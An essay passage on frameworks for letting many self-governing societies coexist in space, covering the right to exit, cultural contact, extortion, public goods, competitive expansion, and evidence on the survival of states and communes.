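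In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony for joining another church had no claim to a share of its property. Hutterites are Christians who own all their property in common. A framework could make leaving easier by giving each person an allotment of matter that no community could take away. A full belt would also need spare places, because people can't use a right to leave if no community has room for them. Keeping one place in a hundred empty would mean leaving the equivalent of 2.4 billion towns unoccupied.

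Allotments and empty homes would not help people whose government had closed the border. Outsiders would have to force it open, which might do damage too. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) gives the example of the British East India Company, which banned the burning of widows in India. Contact with outsiders helped end that cruelty, but the contact came through conquest.

A right to leave also fails if people have no wish to use it. Ramsahoye warns that governments could one day create people whose values already suit the regime. Such a society would still pass Nozick's test. To prevent this, a framework would need rules about how societies may create and raise people, and inspectors who could speak to children in private. These measures would interfere in the matters many communities care about most.

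### Managing contact between cultures

Ramsahoye asks how a world of many cultures could stay that way, and treats the answer as depending on whether each culture holds together over generations and how easily people and ideas cross its borders.

| | Borders nearly closed | Borders open |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures hold together** | Sealed societies that nobody can leave | Lasting variety, with people free to move |
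| **Cultures drift** | Stagnation, with no outside influence to end it | One culture spreads everywhere |

Defences that protect a society from outsiders can also harm its own members. A town that filters outside messages may keep out a very persuasive and destructive ideology, but it also stops its members from learning that life is better elsewhere. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote this part of the article, calls this the symmetry problem. He thinks solving it would require selective defences, and that nobody knows whether such defences are possible.

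Ramsahoye proposes a democratic world federation that guarantees the right to leave a society, enter others and found new ones. AI delegates would represent each culture in a common parliament. If a regime trapped its people, the federation could use targeted, non-violent measures against it, but Ramsahoye doesn't explain what would happen if those measures failed. He also says that if techniques for spreading ideas outpaced defences against them, the system might have to exclude expansionist cultures or even eliminate them. The federation would then be suppressing some of the cultural variety it was meant to protect.

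If every society had to admit anyone who wanted to join, some could not keep their way of life. For example, 200 newcomers to a society of 150 could outvote the people who founded it. Everyone could still have a right to leave, as long as some places would take them.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, doubt that people need to share values to live in peace. Most of them work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, and they are mainly interested in how AI systems should behave among people who disagree. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would agree. In their view, conventions, norms and institutions hold societies together. People obey a court they disagree with because they accept its procedures, fear punishment,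 benefit from the system as a whole or are used to it.

They recommend letting each community shape the AI systems it uses and having many overlapping authorities share power so that no one group can dominate. This supports the idea of local guards with limited tasks and addresses the risk that one AI supplier makes every town alike.

Leibo and colleagues' account is less useful against cruelty inside a closed society. They insist that tolerance has limits, and defend condemning extreme acts such as war crimes as a practical rule that protects coexistence. But a town that secretly tortured its own members might still be a peaceful neighbour. Several of their examples also come from countries that already have courts and police, as when the American federal government forced states to desegregate their schools. Towns in the asteroid belt would have to create such institutions first. Leibo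 and colleagues recognise that any large cooperative project is hard to start, because each party may wait for others to go first and then not contribute.

### Extortion

The case for sharing space among people with different values relied heavily on gains from trade, which extortion could destroy. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay for Forethought, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which leaves him worse off whether he agrees or refuses.

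Only a few threats need to be carried out to do enormous harm, because suffering may be cheaper to produce than anything that would make up for it. Suppose a share e of all resources goes into carrying out threats, and each unit spent that way does w times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The net value of the whole is

V = (1 − e) − w × e

which falls to zero when e = 1 / (1 + w). If w is 10, threats would cancel everything good when they took up about 9 per cent of resources. If w is 100, it would take only 1 per cent.

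Extortion can do damage even when nobody carries out a threat. People with good values are probably less willing to make threats, so they could gradually lose most of what they own to people who are more willing.

The usual answer to extortion is never to give in, because there's no reason to threaten a society that everyone knows will refuse. But the society has to hold firm even when someone carries out a threat to make an example of it, and others have to believe that it will. Superintelligence might make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help a society commit to refusing but would equally help an extorter commit to carrying out threats.

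A law against extortion would help nearly everyone, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that different groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. They say they have not studied threats in depth and that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could inspire people to make them. Isolation offers some protection, since a society can't extort people it has no way to contact.

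### A million galaxy owners

Many societies might also fail to create things that all of them want. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* illustrates this with a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everybody values, perhaps civilisations of happy people. Each owner values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. The table gives one owner's satisfaction, counting a galaxy of their own simulations as 1.

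| What the other 999,999 owners do | This owner makes simulations | This owner makes the shared good |
|---|---|---|
| Make simulations | 1 | 0.001 |
| Make the shared good | 1,000.999 | 1,000 |

If every owner makes the shared good, each values a million galaxies at a thousandth each, for a total of 1,000. That is a thousand times more than each would get if they all made simulations. But each owner does slightly better by making simulations whatever the others do, so without an enforceable agreement they all make simulations and get a value of only 1 each.

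Cooperation is worthwhile when the number of people cooperating is greater than the number of times more each person values a private good than the shared one. In a second example, Forethought imagines 10 billion people with $10,000 each, who value their private simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so cooperation is worthwhile only if more than 5 billion of them take part. If everyone does, each spends $100 on basic needs and $9,900 on the shared good. Without coordination, each would spend $400 on basic needs, $9,600 on simulations and nothing on the shared good.

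Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely, but warns against "massively multipolar worlds with millions of independent polities and no mechanism to compel contributions". In the past, governments have funded public goods on a large scale through taxes. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would let people fund them through voluntary agreements instead, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. Someone might even alter their own mind to stop valuing a public good, and so have no reason to pay for it.

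This is a serious objection to billions of fully independent towns, but it needn't be an objection to many societies. A tax can be modest. If every galaxy owner had to give a tenth of their galaxy to the shared good and kept the rest, each would score

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 100.9

which is a tenth of the possible gain and about a hundred times what they would get with no tax. Societies could agree on such a tax and still govern nine-tenths of their resources entirely by their own rules. Nobody could collect taxes from distant galaxies, though, so the owners would have to agree before sending ships and build the agreement into the machines they sent.

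The thousandfold gain also depends on linear preferences. Forethought notes that people today often give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money does. Such people would not give more if cooperation made giving more effective. With some diminishing preferences, one dictator might fund more of the shared good than a million coordinated owners would, because one person's private wants take fewer resources to satisfy than a million people's.

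Some groups might prefer a good that fewer people share. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist gains ten times as much by cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists as by cooperating with 10 billion people on a universal good. A group whose members all care about the same thing is also an easy target for extortion.

### When expansion beats every other way of life

Societies that never threatened each other could still lose out to faster-growing ones. Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Within thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, though no one had decided that humanity should.

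Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He argued that if nothing can travel faster than light, the settlers at the frontier will be descendants of those who were best at reaching new places first. He used this to predict how long settlers stay in one place and how many ships they send on, without assuming anything about what they enjoy or believe.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. If settled stars are d light-years apart, ships travel at speed v, and each colony waits T years before launching more ships, the frontier moves at

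u = d / (d/v + T)

Suppose the stars are 10 light-years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light. A group whose colonies spend 500 years building cities and making art before sending new ships advances at about 2 per cent of the speed of light. A group whose colonies send new ships after 20 years advances at 25 per cent, or 13 times as fast. If both groups spread in every direction, the faster one would claim about 2,200 times as much space in the same time.

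Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government or strong cooperation among states could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants, or defence could be so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors. He finds it hard to see what else would stop the competition. Someone who thinks each of the three has a 50 per cent chance of existing if the others don't should put the risk at 12.5 per cent or more, setting aside extinction and AI takeover. For the risk to be as low as 1 per cent, each chance would have to be about 78 per cent.

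The Andamanese in the Indian Ocean are a precedent for the defensive route. They kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years after farmers had taken over the mainland, because farmers could not easily reach them. In space, a slow society might keep the rock it already had, even if faster ones claimed all the rest. Assadi also notes a suggestion that patient groups could compete hard at first and live by their real values once they were safe. It is doubtful that they would still have those values after millions of years of competing, since competition can change what people want as well as who wins. He thinks AI systems might help by preserving a society's goals exactly, or restoring them if they drifted.

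Any rule about expansion would have to come early. Nobody who set out later could catch a ship that left at close to the speed of light, so a framework set up only after the first reckless settlers had left could not be enforced on them. Assadi doesn't claim that an evolutionary future would be bad, and much that people value came out of competition. But nobody would have chosen such a future, and one full of societies that existed only to expand would include very few of the ways of life Nozick had in mind.

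### Small states and communes

If Carneiro was roughly right that about 600,000 independent political units existed in 1000 BC, their number has since fallen by an average of 0.27 per cent a year, halving about every 260 years, to the 193 members of the United Nations. At that rate, 240 billion independent towns would become fewer than 200 states in about 7,800 years. The great distances in space could slow this, but history gives little reason to think that small societies last when larger neighbours can reach them.

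In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that conquerors often eliminated states before 1945 but have very rarely done so since. She credits a norm against conquest that the United States supported after the Second World War. The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and has nearly four times as many now because empires broke up. Tuvalu and Luxembourg survive without armies that could stop an invader. This record is good evidence that rules can protect small societies, but it covers only about eighty years, and the rules have depended on powerful countries that could stop supporting them.

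Many small societies would fail without anyone attacking them. The anthropologist Richard Sosis studied 200 communes founded in the United States, mostly in the nineteenth century. Twenty years after their founding, only 6 per cent of the secular communes still existed, compared with 39 per cent of the religious ones. If the failure rate was constant, half the secular communes would have closed within 5 years and half the religious ones within 15.

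In a later study of 83 communes, Sosis and Eric Bressler found that religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more of their members, such as giving up alcohol, meat or contact with outsiders. Stricter demands made no such difference in secular communes. One interpretation is that sacrifices drive away people who aren't committed, and that religious belief makes them seem worthwhile to those who stay. This complicates a framework built on free exit, because some of the practices that helped communes last also made leaving harder.

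The Hutterites show that a demanding community can last for centuries. About 50,000 of them live in some 500 colonies, mainly in Canada and the northern United States, and a colony usually divides when it reaches about 150 people. They live inside countries that defend them, enforce their contracts and take in anyone who leaves.

Many nineteenth-century communes were poor, indebted farms. Machines that provided food and housing would remove that cause of failure, but they would do much less about quarrels over leadership, sex, money and doctrine. If towns in the belt closed as often as the religious communes did, about 11 billion would close every year, and 110 trillion people would need somewhere else to live.
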